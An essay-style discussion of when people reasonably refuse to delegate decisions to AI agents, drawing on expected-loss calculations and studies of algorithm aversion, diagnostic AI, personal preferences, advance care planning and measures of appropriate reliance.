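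Beliefs about an AI's accuracy influence what people delegate to it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants could hand over questions about grammar, travel and images to an AI. They delegated far more readily when they expected it to answer correctly, although the link was weaker for images, where most people delegated anyway. A person who refuses because of the stakes may therefore be relying on an unstated belief about accuracy.

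### When the AI's mistakes are rarer but worse

The rule above treats all errors as equally costly. In practice, a decision-maker can be wrong less often and still do more damage.

Suppose an AI errs 10% of the time. A tenth of its errors cost 100, and the rest cost 1. A person errs 15% of the time, but only one in a hundred of her errors costs 100. Their expected losses per decision are:

AI: 0.10 × (0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 1) = 1.09

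person: 0.15 × (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.30

The person makes 50% more mistakes than the AI, but her expected loss is less than a third of the AI's. To match her expected loss, the AI would have to cut the share of its errors that are serious from 10% to about 2%.

A traveller who books for herself might often get a slightly noisy room but would hardly ever book the wrong month. An agent might avoid noisy rooms more often but occasionally book the wrong month, leaving her family with nowhere to sleep on the night of the wedding. An accuracy score that counts both mistakes equally would make the agent look better than the traveller. She needs to know how serious the agent's errors are as well as how frequent.

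Serious errors are hard to find by testing because they are rare. The AI in the example makes a serious error in 1% of its decisions, so a test of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of finding none. The person makes a serious error in 0.15% of her decisions. To be 95% confident that an AI does better, a tester would need about 2,000 decisions in a row without a serious error. Few users could run such a test, so the developer or an outside evaluator would have to run it.

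This is probably the best version of the argument from high stakes, but it still depends on what kind of errors the AI makes. People also make terrible mistakes when they are tired or in a hurry, and a program that checks every date may prevent some of them. Users can often limit the damage too. If the agent can only make bookings that are cheap to cancel, the worst error might cost 10 instead of 100, which would cut the AI's expected loss from 1.09 to 0.19. With the same limit, the person's expected loss would be 0.16, so most of her advantage disappears.

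### Unknown accuracy, irreversible harm and accountability

Not knowing how good an AI is doesn't by itself justify refusing to trust it with something important, though people often give this reason. Suppose an AI's error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, for an average of 10%. For a single decision, its expected loss is the same as that of an AI known to err 10% of the time. If an error costs $1,000, a person who errs 15% of the time saves $50 on average by delegating the decision, leaving aside the value of control.

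She can do better by first trying the AI on small decisions to learn which kind it is, then delegating the large ones only if its error rate is 2%. Half the time she saves $130 per decision, and the other half she keeps the decision and avoids losing $30, so her average saving rises from $50 to $65. High stakes are therefore a good reason to test an AI before delegating. With a new agent that nobody has tested, she has no basis for assuming an average error rate of 10%, so she can reasonably refuse until there is some evidence.

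L is larger when harm is irreversible, because an error that can be undone causes only the trouble of undoing it. A hotel booking with free cancellation is low-stakes even if the room is expensive. But a person's own mistakes can be irreversible too, so irreversibility is a reason for her to decide herself only if she is less likely than the agent to make such mistakes. She might be, because an agent can transfer money within seconds, while a person who feels unsure can sleep on it. She could still delegate and get the same protection by requiring the agent to wait for her approval before irreversible steps, provided she actually reads what she approves.

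A human who is accountable for mistakes can be a better delegate than a more accurate AI. Suppose each booking mistake costs a traveller $1,000. A human travel agent who makes mistakes 15% of the time but repays $800 of each loss leaves her with an expected loss of $30 (15% of $200). An AI agent that makes mistakes 10% of the time, from a company that repays nothing, leaves her with an expected loss of $100. This is a reason to hire the travel agent, but not to book the trip herself. If she also made mistakes 15% of the time, she would expect to lose $150, because nobody would compensate her.

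When other people bear the harm, they also need someone to explain the decision and correct it. If a hospital adopts an AI and nobody there will answer for its mistakes, a patient has a good reason to object even if the AI is very accurate. The hospital could meet that objection by making a named doctor responsible for what the AI does.

### Why one visible mistake can count for too much

The argument from high stakes depends on people judging errors fairly, but there is evidence that they judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than their own. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in five studies in 2015. Before choosing whose forecasts would determine their bonus, different groups of participants saw a statistical model's results on practice cases, their own results, both, or neither.

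Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's results and their own, and the model had been more accurate for 83% of them. In the first study, people with no experience of the model rated their confidence in it at 3.04 out of 5, and those who had seen only its results rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves, although those errors were larger than the model's.

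The model's advantage was sometimes large. In two of the studies, participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Their rankings were off by more than eight places on average, and the model's by just over four. Choosing the model would have earned them an average bonus of about 48 cents instead of 30. Yet those who had seen it perform were again less likely to choose it. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so the model usually had to seem better to be chosen.

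Dietvorst and colleagues did not vary the stakes, and nobody could win more than $10. Their model was also a simple formula that could not explain a forecast or indicate uncertainty. Newer systems can do both, and people don't always lose confidence after using them. In *AdvisorX* (Jiang, Haroon and colleagues, 2026), eight academic advisors at a US university reviewed answers that an AI had drafted to students' questions. Half of them said their initial concerns had eased, partly because the system cited its sources and indicated when it was uncertain. A study of eight advisors can show that there are exceptions to the pattern Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015, but not how common they are.

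One of these advisors said beforehand that even if a chatbot was right 99% of the time, "that 1% is going to make it completely useless for me." She has a sensible reason for this, though it may sound like the same double standard. If she can't tell which answers are wrong and a wrong one could delay a student's graduation, she has to check them all, so the chatbot saves her little time. High stakes make checking more important, and the time it takes should count when deciding whether to delegate.

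### Hoping for a perfect answer

Dietvorst later offered another explanation for why people reject better algorithms. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* summarizes nine studies he published with Soaham Bharti in 2020. Dietvorst and Bharti argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12. People therefore like a decision-maker with a good chance of being almost exactly right, even if it sometimes misses by a lot.

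Suppose a person's disappointment equals the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes her a disappointment of 2. Her own forecasts are exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half, so their average error is 5, but her average disappointment is only about 1.6. She therefore prefers her own forecasts, although their average error is larger.

This matters most when nobody could predict the outcome exactly. Chicago Booth describes experiments in which Dietvorst and Bharti varied how predictable the task was and let participants choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast, like any forecaster's, fell as uncertainty rose. Yet participants chose their own forecasts more often as uncertainty rose, even when they recognized that the algorithm did better on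 average. They thought they had a better chance of being exactly right.

Dietvorst and Bharti varied uncertainty rather than stakes, but many important decisions in medicine, investing and driving are uncertain. In these fields, one large error may also do far more damage than several small ones. If harm grows with the square of the error, as it might with the dose of a dangerous drug, the algorithm in the example above causes 16 units of harm, while the person causes an average of 50. In that case, hoping for a perfect answer is an especially bad reason to refuse to delegate.

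The researchers concluded that waiting for better technology won't persuade people in such fields, because some uncertainty will always remain. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic about current AI. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might expect a learning algorithm to become almost perfect eventually, though he had not studied whether they do.

### Do people delegate less when more is at stake?

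Some experiments found that people were more willing to delegate to AI when the stakes were higher, although the argument from high stakes would have them refuse more often. *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) reports that people preferred to delegate decisions to an AI rather than to a human agent, especially when the decisions involved losses. More information about how the delegate worked increased delegation to humans but not to AI. The article appeared before the release of ChatGPT, but in Hüholt and Szech's newer donation experiment, people also delegated to the AI somewhat more when the donation could be real.

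Neither result shows that most people would rather use an AI than decide for themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) compares people with and without money at stake, although it covers advice rather than delegation. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer, and some could ask an AI for help. The researchers chose questions that this AI nearly always got wrong. In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

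| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment with money** | | |
| Times people asked the AI, out of six | 5.44 | 4.93 |
| Correct answers, AI available | 10% | 17% |
| Correct answers, no AI | 28% | 33% |
| **Second experiment, with reminders of the money** | | |
| Times people asked the AI, out of six | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Correct answers, AI available | 11% | 16% |
| Correct answers, no AI | 28% | 27% |

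People used the AI somewhat less when they had money to lose, and they gave more correct answers as a result. But they still asked it about most of the questions, and they did much worse than people who had no AI. Relying less on the AI helped here because the AI was wrong, but it would have lowered their scores if the AI had been accurate.

Another defence of keeping an important decision is that people take more care when a lot depends on it. Among people without AI, money improved answers in the first experiment but not in the second. Extra effort can help someone who rushes, but it can't supply a fact she doesn't know. The sums were tiny, so people might try much harder over a decision about their health.

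Surveys can ask about far more serious decisions, but the answers have no consequences. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries about four roles that an AI might take. The table shows the average share who agreed and the lowest and highest national figures.

| Role | Average | Range across countries |
|---|---|---|
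| Companion for day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8–89.2% |
| Mental-health advisor | 60.6% | 33.0–85.9% |
| Teacher for one's child | 49.8% | 24.9–77.4% |
| Doctor | 45.3% | 25.6–71.3% |

The order fits the idea that people are less willing to use AI when a mistake would be more serious, but the survey didn't ask about stakes, and the questions differed in other ways. The companion was there "to support me in day-to-day tasks," which describes an assistant more than a friend. The mental-health question mentioned only "a minor mental health challenge." Both questions asked whether people would use the service, while the medical question asked whether they would let an AI doctor diagnose them, which sounds more like giving up a decision. The answers date from July and August 2023, and attitudes may have changed a lot since.

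Even so, almost half of respondents in 2023 said they would let an AI diagnose them. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, 49.3% of men and 34.8% of women would accept the AI doctor, while the gap for the companion was only about four points. If stakes alone determined people's answers, those facing the same possible harm would answer more alike.

People who trusted online information were more willing to accept AI in every role. The predicted share who would accept an AI doctor rose from 30.4% among people with fairly low trust to 54.5% among those with fairly high trust. For an AI companion, it rose from 82.0% to 90.8%, but that share had less room to increase. The larger rise for the doctor would fit the rule, since a belief about accuracy should matter more when an error does more harm, but trust in online information is only a rough proxy for belief in an AI doctor's accuracy.

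### High stakes or an action that can't be undone?

People who say the stakes are too high may mean that they could not undo the AI's action. To compare high stakes with actions that can't be undone, Pochampally, An and Chen (*Assistant or Actor?*, 2026) had 20 computer science students use an AI agent called OpenClaw for five tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

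| Task | Stakes, as the researchers rated them | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check it | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

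All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, though the researchers considered the assignment more important. Some of the students had told the agent to send the email, and one of these still thought it should have let a person review the message first. In the assignment task, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before submitting anything, so the agent's output was a kind of advice despite the high stakes.

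Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone weren't enough to cause this reaction. They don't claim that irreversibility caused it, because the email also reached another person, and an awkward message to a professor is embarrassing in a way that a wrong file isn't. The students also gave the email task the lowest rating for success, 3.70 compared with 4.80 for the assignment, so some of the lost trust may reflect doubts about the email itself. Because the researchers used a test account and invented documents, nobody's grade or reputation was at risk.

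Most of these students did not want to do the work themselves. After the session, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews before the agent acted, and all 20 were still willing to use it. Reviewing the email would have taken them perhaps half a minute and removed the main objection, whereas refusing the agent altogether would have lost them the time it saved on all five tasks.

A preview doesn't remove every objection. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the advisors could edit every draft before a student saw it. One question came from a student at risk of failing a course. Most advisors judged the AI's draft accurate but still preferred to reply personally, saying that the situation was complex and urgent and that the student needed to hear from a human. For them, even a correct answer could be a failure if it came from an AI. High stakes can justify keeping a decision for this reason,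 and better accuracy wouldn't change that.

### What refusing can cost a patient

Medicine is the field people most often call high-stakes, and refusing AI there may now do great harm. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* accompanied a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system coordinates AI models to question a simulated patient, order tests and reach a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the system's results on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a separate set of more typical emergency cases.

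| Cases | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 83% correct | 36% correct with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| Typical emergency | 80% correct | 47% correct |

On the very hard cases, the physicians with references were wrong 64% of the time and the AI 17%. Under the rule, a patient should choose such a physician over the AI only if she values having a human decide at least 47% as much as avoiding a missed diagnosis. For the emergency cases, the figure is 33%. These gaps are far larger than the five points in the earlier example, so if they held in a hospital, modest doubts about the AI would not justify refusing it.

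It is uncertain whether these results would hold in a clinic, because a simulated case leaves out a lot of what happens there. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The physician or AI started with a short summary and had to ask for everything else. A language model with the complete case file answered the questions and supplied test results, inventing plausible ones for tests missing from the file. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged only eight as potentially problematic, so it probably didn't give the diagnosis away. But a real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or be too embarrassed to answer it, and a physician can also learn something from how the patient looks and moves.

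The scoring leaves out how harmful each error would be. In the 2025 version, another language model rated every diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as correct. A diagnosis in the right general category with a major error scored 3, and one that would probably lead to harmful care scored 1, but both counted as wrong. The percentage of correct diagnoses therefore can't show whether the AI makes rarer but worse mistakes. The separate scores would be more useful to anyone who wants to refuse the system because of the stakes.

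The physicians also worked at a disadvantage. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticized the earlier version because its 21 physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. Microsoft's newer results partly answer this, since access to references raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%, still far behind the AI. But the physicians worked alone, and the study did not test teams of specialists. A generalist baffled by one of these cases would normally refer the patient to someone else, so the AI's advantage over the care the patient would eventually receive may be smaller.

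The study also measured diagnoses, not whether patients got better. Microsoft plans to test the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The company has not given a start date, according to EconoTimes.

Until those results are available, a patient can reasonably refuse to let the AI alone decide her treatment. She has much less reason to ignore its diagnosis. If her doctor has failed to explain her symptoms, the AI might suggest a cause that a simple test can confirm or rule out, and the doctor can still make the final decision. She would then lose the benefit of the AI's accuracy only when the AI was right and her doctor dismissed its suggestion.

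## How is a clear personal preference different?

A person with a clear personal preference can turn down an AI's help without doubting the AI. For example, a traveller who wants the hotel where she stayed last spring has already chosen, so even an agent with information on every hotel in the city would have nothing left to decide. By contrast, a patient who refuses an AI diagnosis because an error could kill her is making a claim about the AI, and better results could prove her wrong.

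Someone who already knows which hotel she wants can still tell an AI agent to book it, which saves her ten minutes without letting the agent make the decision. A clear preference is therefore a reason to keep a decision, but not a reason to avoid AI agents. Someone who always knows what she wants may even delegate more work than other people, because she can give exact instructions.

Her reasoning comes down to a short formula:

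gain from delegating = t − (1 − m) × L

Here t is how much she values not having to choose, m is the chance that the AI picks the option she wants, and L is how much she would mind getting a different one. When she already knows what she wants, choosing takes no effort, so t is about zero, and she would only break even by delegating even if the AI always picked correctly. If she has no preference, L is about zero, and she gains whatever effort she saves. This fits the donation experiment, in which people who found the choice easy delegated less, although a choice can also be easy because a person doesn't care.

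The formula treats what she wants as the right answer. That is reasonable for a hotel room, but not for every decision.

### A meal, a diagnosis and a pension

The right dinner order depends only on what the diner will enjoy. If she has eaten the restaurant's mushroom risotto before and wants it again, the risotto is the right order, even if an AI recommends the sea bass. But she may be ordering the risotto because it is the only dish she recognizes. Her preference for it over dishes she can't picture is weak evidence of which she would enjoy most, and an AI that knows she loves smoked fish might choose better.

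A diagnosis has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A runner with a swollen knee may feel certain that he has torn a ligament, but this is a belief about his knee, not a preference, and it gives him no reason to reject a diagnosis from an AI with a better record than his. His preferences determine what to do next. If the ligament is torn, he may prefer surgery and the chance to run again, or he may prefer to avoid the operation and take up cycling. Beliefs and preferences like these are easy to confuse because both come up in the same appointment and both feel like knowing his own body.

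Choosing a pension fund is a mixed case, because a saver can have a clear goal without knowing which fund will best meet it. She may know that she wants a steady income from the age of 67 and no money in tobacco companies, but that only rules out some of the funds. If she picks one of the others because she knows its name, she is guessing, even if it feels like a matter of taste. Suppose she invests £10,000 for 30 years and it grows by 5% a year before fees. She ends up with about £40,800 if the annual fee is 0.2%, and about £30,600 if it is 1.2%. If the familiar fund charges the higher fee, her clear preference was for the income rather than the fund, unless the name is worth £10,000 to her.

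Automated advice can help people reach their goals. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, ran a ten-week experiment comparing people who invested on their own, people who received advice from a program, and people whose program carried out its recommendations by default. The programs helped investors avoid mistakes and made them more likely to keep investing, but no more likely to start.

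But a clear goal doesn't protect the saver from bad advice about how to reach it. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), a study by three economists found that biased AI recommendations can steer people away from the best investment even if they would have chosen very well alone. The economists argue that telling customers about the use of AI isn't enough, because the objectives the provider has built into it are what matter. The saver therefore still needs to know whether the program is designed to serve her goal or the provider's profits.

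### What would change the person's mind?

The four reasons for refusing are easiest to tell apart by asking what would have to change before the person would delegate.

| Reason for refusing | What would answer it | An example for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Better evidence | The agent correctly guesses which hotels she chose on past trips |
| High stakes | A lower or better-known risk | Free cancellation and a limit on what the agent can spend |
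| Wish for control | A price | A discount big enough to make up for not choosing |
| Clear preference | Nothing | She has already picked her hotel |

There is some evidence that people respond in these ways. Sunstein and Reisch found that a brief account of an algorithm's data made many people more favourable towards the algorithm. Evidence is less likely to persuade someone who wants control. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf told participants that the delegates performed better than the participants themselves, who still used them too little. But many people who want control will trade it for other benefits. In experiments by Schaap and Bosse, investors gave up the final say for a higher return.

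A clear preference leaves the agent's developer nothing to fix. The traveller's answer would change only if her options or her wishes did. If her hotel is full, she has to choose among places she has never seen and may be glad to let the agent do it.

In this test, a traveller's willingness to delegate for money doesn't show that she wants control, because a large enough payment would overcome almost any reason for refusing. She might accept £500 to let the agent book a room even if she thinks it will probably choose a bad one. If she still asks to be paid after agreeing that the agent chooses as well as she does, that is a sign that she wants control.

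People often have more than one reason for refusing to delegate. A saver might say that an AI hasn't seen enough pensions like hers, and that she wants to choose for herself anyway. She expects the AI's choice to leave her £30 a year worse off, and she values choosing for herself at £20 a year, so she thinks delegating would cost her £50 a year. A discount of £25 a year wouldn't be enough to change her mind. Nor would proof that the AI would do exactly as well as she would, because she would still lose the £20. She would delegate if she had both the proof and the discount. A researcher who tried only one change at a time would miss this, and might conclude that neither reason was real. The researcher needs to test four versions of the offer: unchanged, with the proof, with the discount, and with both.

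"I already know what I want" can also be a polite excuse. A man whose sister-in-law works for an AI company may find it easier to say this than to tell her he doesn't trust its booking agent. She could ask which hotel he wants. If he can't name one, he has no clear preference. If he can, she could suggest that the agent book that exact hotel. If he has nothing against the agent, he has little reason to object, apart from the bother of setting it up or sharing his card details.

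She would learn more by asking him about a trip where he doesn't care which hotel he gets, such as one night at an airport between flights. If he still won't let the agent choose, something besides a clear preference is stopping him. He might distrust the agent, but he might also enjoy choosing hotels, so she would then have to try the other changes in the table. She should make him real offers if she can, because he can answer imaginary ones by repeating the excuse, and even a sincere person may misjudge what would change his mind.

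### Can an AI act on a preference it knows?

Someone with a clear preference has nothing left to decide, but an AI with information about that preference could still act on it without being told to. The traveller's agent might find the wedding in her calendar and book the hotel she used last spring before she has thought about it.

People leave things out when they describe what they want. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. It may choose one with an extremely long layover and a non-refundable ticket, which she didn't think to rule out. In their lottery experiment, past choices were a slightly better guide than written instructions. When the two conflicted, Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. Two agents with the same information about a person may therefore act differently.

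People may also not want an agent that imitates them. In the lottery experiment mentioned earlier, Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and a co-author found that people were more willing to delegate to an algorithm that always picked the option with the highest average payoff than to one that imitated their own past choices. The imitating algorithm was supposed to rely on "modern decision science" and to avoid clearly bad options.

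This is surprising, because the imitating algorithm should suit people's tastes better. Given a choice between a certain £40 and an even chance of £100 or nothing, the first algorithm would take the gamble, which pays £50 on average. If a cautious woman had always taken the certain money, the imitating algorithm would take the £40 for her, as she would probably want.

There are several possible explanations. If people can easily choose between two lotteries themselves, an algorithm that makes the choice they would have made saves them almost no effort, while one that maximizes their average payoff does arithmetic they may find hard. They may also regard their earlier caution as a mistake and not want an algorithm to copy it. Or they may have understood only the payoff-maximizing algorithm's rule, since anyone can check an average payoff but "modern decision science" could mean almost anything.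 The researchers could rule out that people were mainly dissatisfied with what the algorithms chose.

Participants mostly stuck with their initial decision about delegating. But after a lottery paid nothing, they became more likely to abandon the imitating algorithm, though not the one that maximized the average payoff. Anyone who understands the maximizing rule knows that a good gamble sometimes pays nothing, whereas people who lose with an algorithm meant to choose as they would can always tell themselves they would have chosen differently.

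People find an algorithm based on their own preferences more attractive when the alternative serves somebody else. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, measured people's preferences and then gave them choices with personalized recommendations. People chose options with a higher expected value when the algorithm worked only for their benefit. They would pay for this algorithm over one that favoured the platform, but the amount was only weakly related to how much they gained.

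Telling someone what an AI expects her to choose can also change what she chooses. *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) tested this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another player who has no say. The researchers trained an AI on past decisions in the game and showed new players a personal prediction of what they would do. These players sent less than players who saw no prediction. In another version, an earlier participant decided whether to pass the prediction on. Giving fell most when that person deliberately withheld it.

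Gorny and colleagues studied reactance, a hostile reaction to the feeling that someone is limiting one's freedom. Some players may instead have taken a low prediction as permission to be selfish. This can't explain the largest drop, because the players in that group saw no prediction. They may have resented someone else keeping information about them. The results also suggest that an AI that predicts people well in private could do worse once they see its predictions. If the agent tells the traveller that she will want her usual hotel, she may feel like trying another.

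### Shared values don't guarantee permission to act

A person might accept an AI's decision more readily if it shared her values as well as predicting her choices. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain about their values and then gave each of them three AI advisors. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation at work. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the advisors replied as follows:

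- The first recommended the party, because being there shows that you care.
- The second also recommended the party, but because it would be good for your reputation.
- The third recommended staying home, because you can be a better friend if you don't overextend yourself.

After eight dilemmas, participants considered some new tasks, for which they could use one of the three advisors or turn them all down. They turned them all down 12% of the time when they would only consult the advisor, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The questions about consulting and acting covered the same six tasks, so the tasks themselves can't explain the difference between 12% and 38%.

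Three of those tasks were personal, such as responding to an apology, and three affected other people, such as screening job candidates. People refused to let any advisor act about as often in the personal cases (37%) as in the others (40%). When they did let one act, they chose each of the three advisors about equally often, even though the first shared both their values and the decision those values favoured.

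Park and colleagues also looked at how strongly each participant favoured one of the competing values over the other. This is related to having a clear preference about a task, but not the same. The table shows how often people turned down every advisor.

| What the advisor would do | Weaker values | Middle | Stronger values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give advice | 5% | 15% | 17% |
| Draft a message | 16% | 24% | 41% |

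The share of people who would let an advisor act ranged from 33% to 45%, with no reliable link to the strength of their values. People with firm values apparently had less use for advice, perhaps because they had less left to decide. But people with weak values were also less willing to let an advisor act than to take advice, so their refusal probably had other causes, such as a wish for control or worry about the result.

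These comparisons were exploratory, and all the tasks were imaginary. Participants also had to pick an advisor for each new task without seeing what it would do, so some may have refused because they didn't know what they were agreeing to. People still accepted one of the three advisors 62% of the time, even when it would act for them.

### Speaking for someone who no longer can

An AI that knows a person's preferences would be most useful when that person can't state them. Advance care planning prepares for this situation by having people record what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people in Singapore trained an AI agent to speak for them. They told it which daily activities mattered to them, what they wanted from care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.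 They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and decided in each whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after deciding.

Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of the 75 cases, or 86.7%. That figure overstates how well the agent predicted their choices, because in nine of those cases the participant had first chosen the opposite and then accepted the agent's answer. The agent matched people's own first choices in 56 cases, or about 75%. Based on the published decisions, a rule that gave everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53. That rule depends on already knowing the most common answers, and the sample is tiny, but there is little sign that the agent's personal information helped it much.

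The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret. The agent's reasons may have helped people see what they really wanted, or the agent may have talked them out of it by arguing fluently. A participant can think it over and correct the agent during a workshop, but once she is unconscious, nobody can ask her which of these happened.

Human proxies aren't reliable either. In research cited by Sim and colleagues, they misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. Six of the 15 participants couldn't name anyone they would trust with the role, so their alternative might be a doctor who has never met them. In the group discussions, participants imagined an AI agent helping them work out their values, defending their earlier wishes if relatives disagreed, or acting as a proxy whose decisions a person had to approve.

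### When a clear preference is mistaken or doesn't last

A person can be sure of what she wants because she has a fact wrong. The traveller may want last spring's hotel for its quiet rooms, not knowing that a nightclub has since opened next door. If the agent tells her, she may change her mind at once, because she wanted the hotel only as a way to get a quiet room, much as the saver wanted the familiar fund only as a way to get an income. She can benefit from the agent's advice without delegating the decision, as long as she hears it before she acts.

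Habits can be mistaken for preferences too. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan and colleagues (2025) registered an experiment to test whether algorithms misread people more when they learn from automatic choices. Snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones, and people may not endorse them on reflection. The same could happen with a harmless choice like a hotel. If a tired traveller always taps the first one on the list, her agent may wrongly infer that she prefers whatever comes first.

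Some preferences depend on how the question is asked. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (2026) reports a survey that asked experienced US investors the kind of questions automated advisors ask about risk. The order of the answer options significantly changed which ones people picked. In a trial with a leading automated advisor in China, this effect carried over into the advice. The saver could check her answers by taking the questionnaire again a week later with the options reversed. If she now wants a noticeably riskier fund, she can't reject the AI's choice by saying she knows how much risk she wants.

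Preferences also change for good reasons. Within a single workshop, nine of the 15 participants in the study by Sim and colleagues revised at least one preference they had given the agent. One of them, after reading about a long decline that ended in a nursing home, lowered both the pain and the expense she would accept for a longer life from 5 out of 10 to 1. She said that CPR would be a "burdensome life-prolonging measure." She had probably been sincere about the 5, but she hadn't yet pictured that situation.

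People often find out what they want by choosing, or by imagining the choice in detail, so an agent that acts on today's preferences may prevent them from forming new ones. This is an objection to letting an AI act on known preferences at all. It is a good reason to choose a first pension or plan a first trip abroad oneself, but a weak one for someone ordering her favourite risotto for the twentieth time, who has little left to discover. The objection is therefore strongest for people who aren't sure what they want.

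Such people can still use an AI to check their preference. When participants in the study by Park and colleagues chose which of three advisors to ask about a dilemma, they picked one more often than either of the others, 40% of the time. This advisor appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. The researchers can't say whether people were looking for a challenge. But hearing a good argument for the other option is an easy way to test a preference, and if the preference survives, the person can act on it with more confidence.

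## When is refusing the right choice?

A traveller who already knows which hotel she wants loses nothing by making the decision herself. If she doesn't know, an AI agent might find her a better room than she would, or a worse one. Researchers define appropriate reliance as relying on an AI where it does better than the person would, and not where it does worse. Over-reliance is relying on it where it does worse, and under-reliance is not relying on it where it does better. By this standard, refusing to delegate is a mistake only when the AI would have done better.

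### How researchers measure reliance on advice

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) turned these ideas into two measures. A person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. The researchers count only cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both. When the two answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

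relative AI reliance = times she switches to the AI's right answer ÷ times she was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times she keeps her own right answer ÷ times she was right and the AI was wrong

Someone who could always tell which answer was right would score 100% on both measures. Someone who ignores the AI scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and someone who always obeys it scores the reverse. Neither score is therefore very informative alone.

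Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake and earned 12 cents for each right answer. Half saw only the AI's answer, while the others also saw which words had influenced it. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked reviews on which it was right only half the time so that people would often get bad advice.

| | AI's answer only | With influential words highlighted |
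|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Without the highlighted words, people mostly stuck with their first answer whoever was right. They switched to the AI's right answers 29.6% of the time and gave up their own right answers for its wrong ones 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the other 71.9%, when people kept their own right answer, as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice, but the similar switching rates in the first column suggest otherwise.

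Schemmer and colleagues call reliance across a whole task appropriate only if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither group met that standard, which is demanding because a person who always follows a better AI only equals it. The researchers accept that always following the AI can still be the best policy. They write that if nobody can tell the AI's errors from its right answers, people should follow whichever does better on average, the person or the AI.

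*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches to measuring reliance. Ten experiments used the two measures above. Another ten used an older approach that counts every case, including those where the AI and the person agreed from the start. If both are wrong and the person keeps her answer, the older approach records over-reliance, although the AI may have had no influence on her. So over-reliance rates from different studies can't be compared without checking how each study counted. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were laypeople rather than experts in the task.

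In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic objection that the usual definition relies on hindsight. A person who follows an AI that is right 95% of the time will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and the usual definition counts each of these cases as over-reliance even if she couldn't have foreseen the error. Guo and colleagues instead compare her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. When her own judgment differs from the AI's, she over-relies if she sides with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies if she does so less often.

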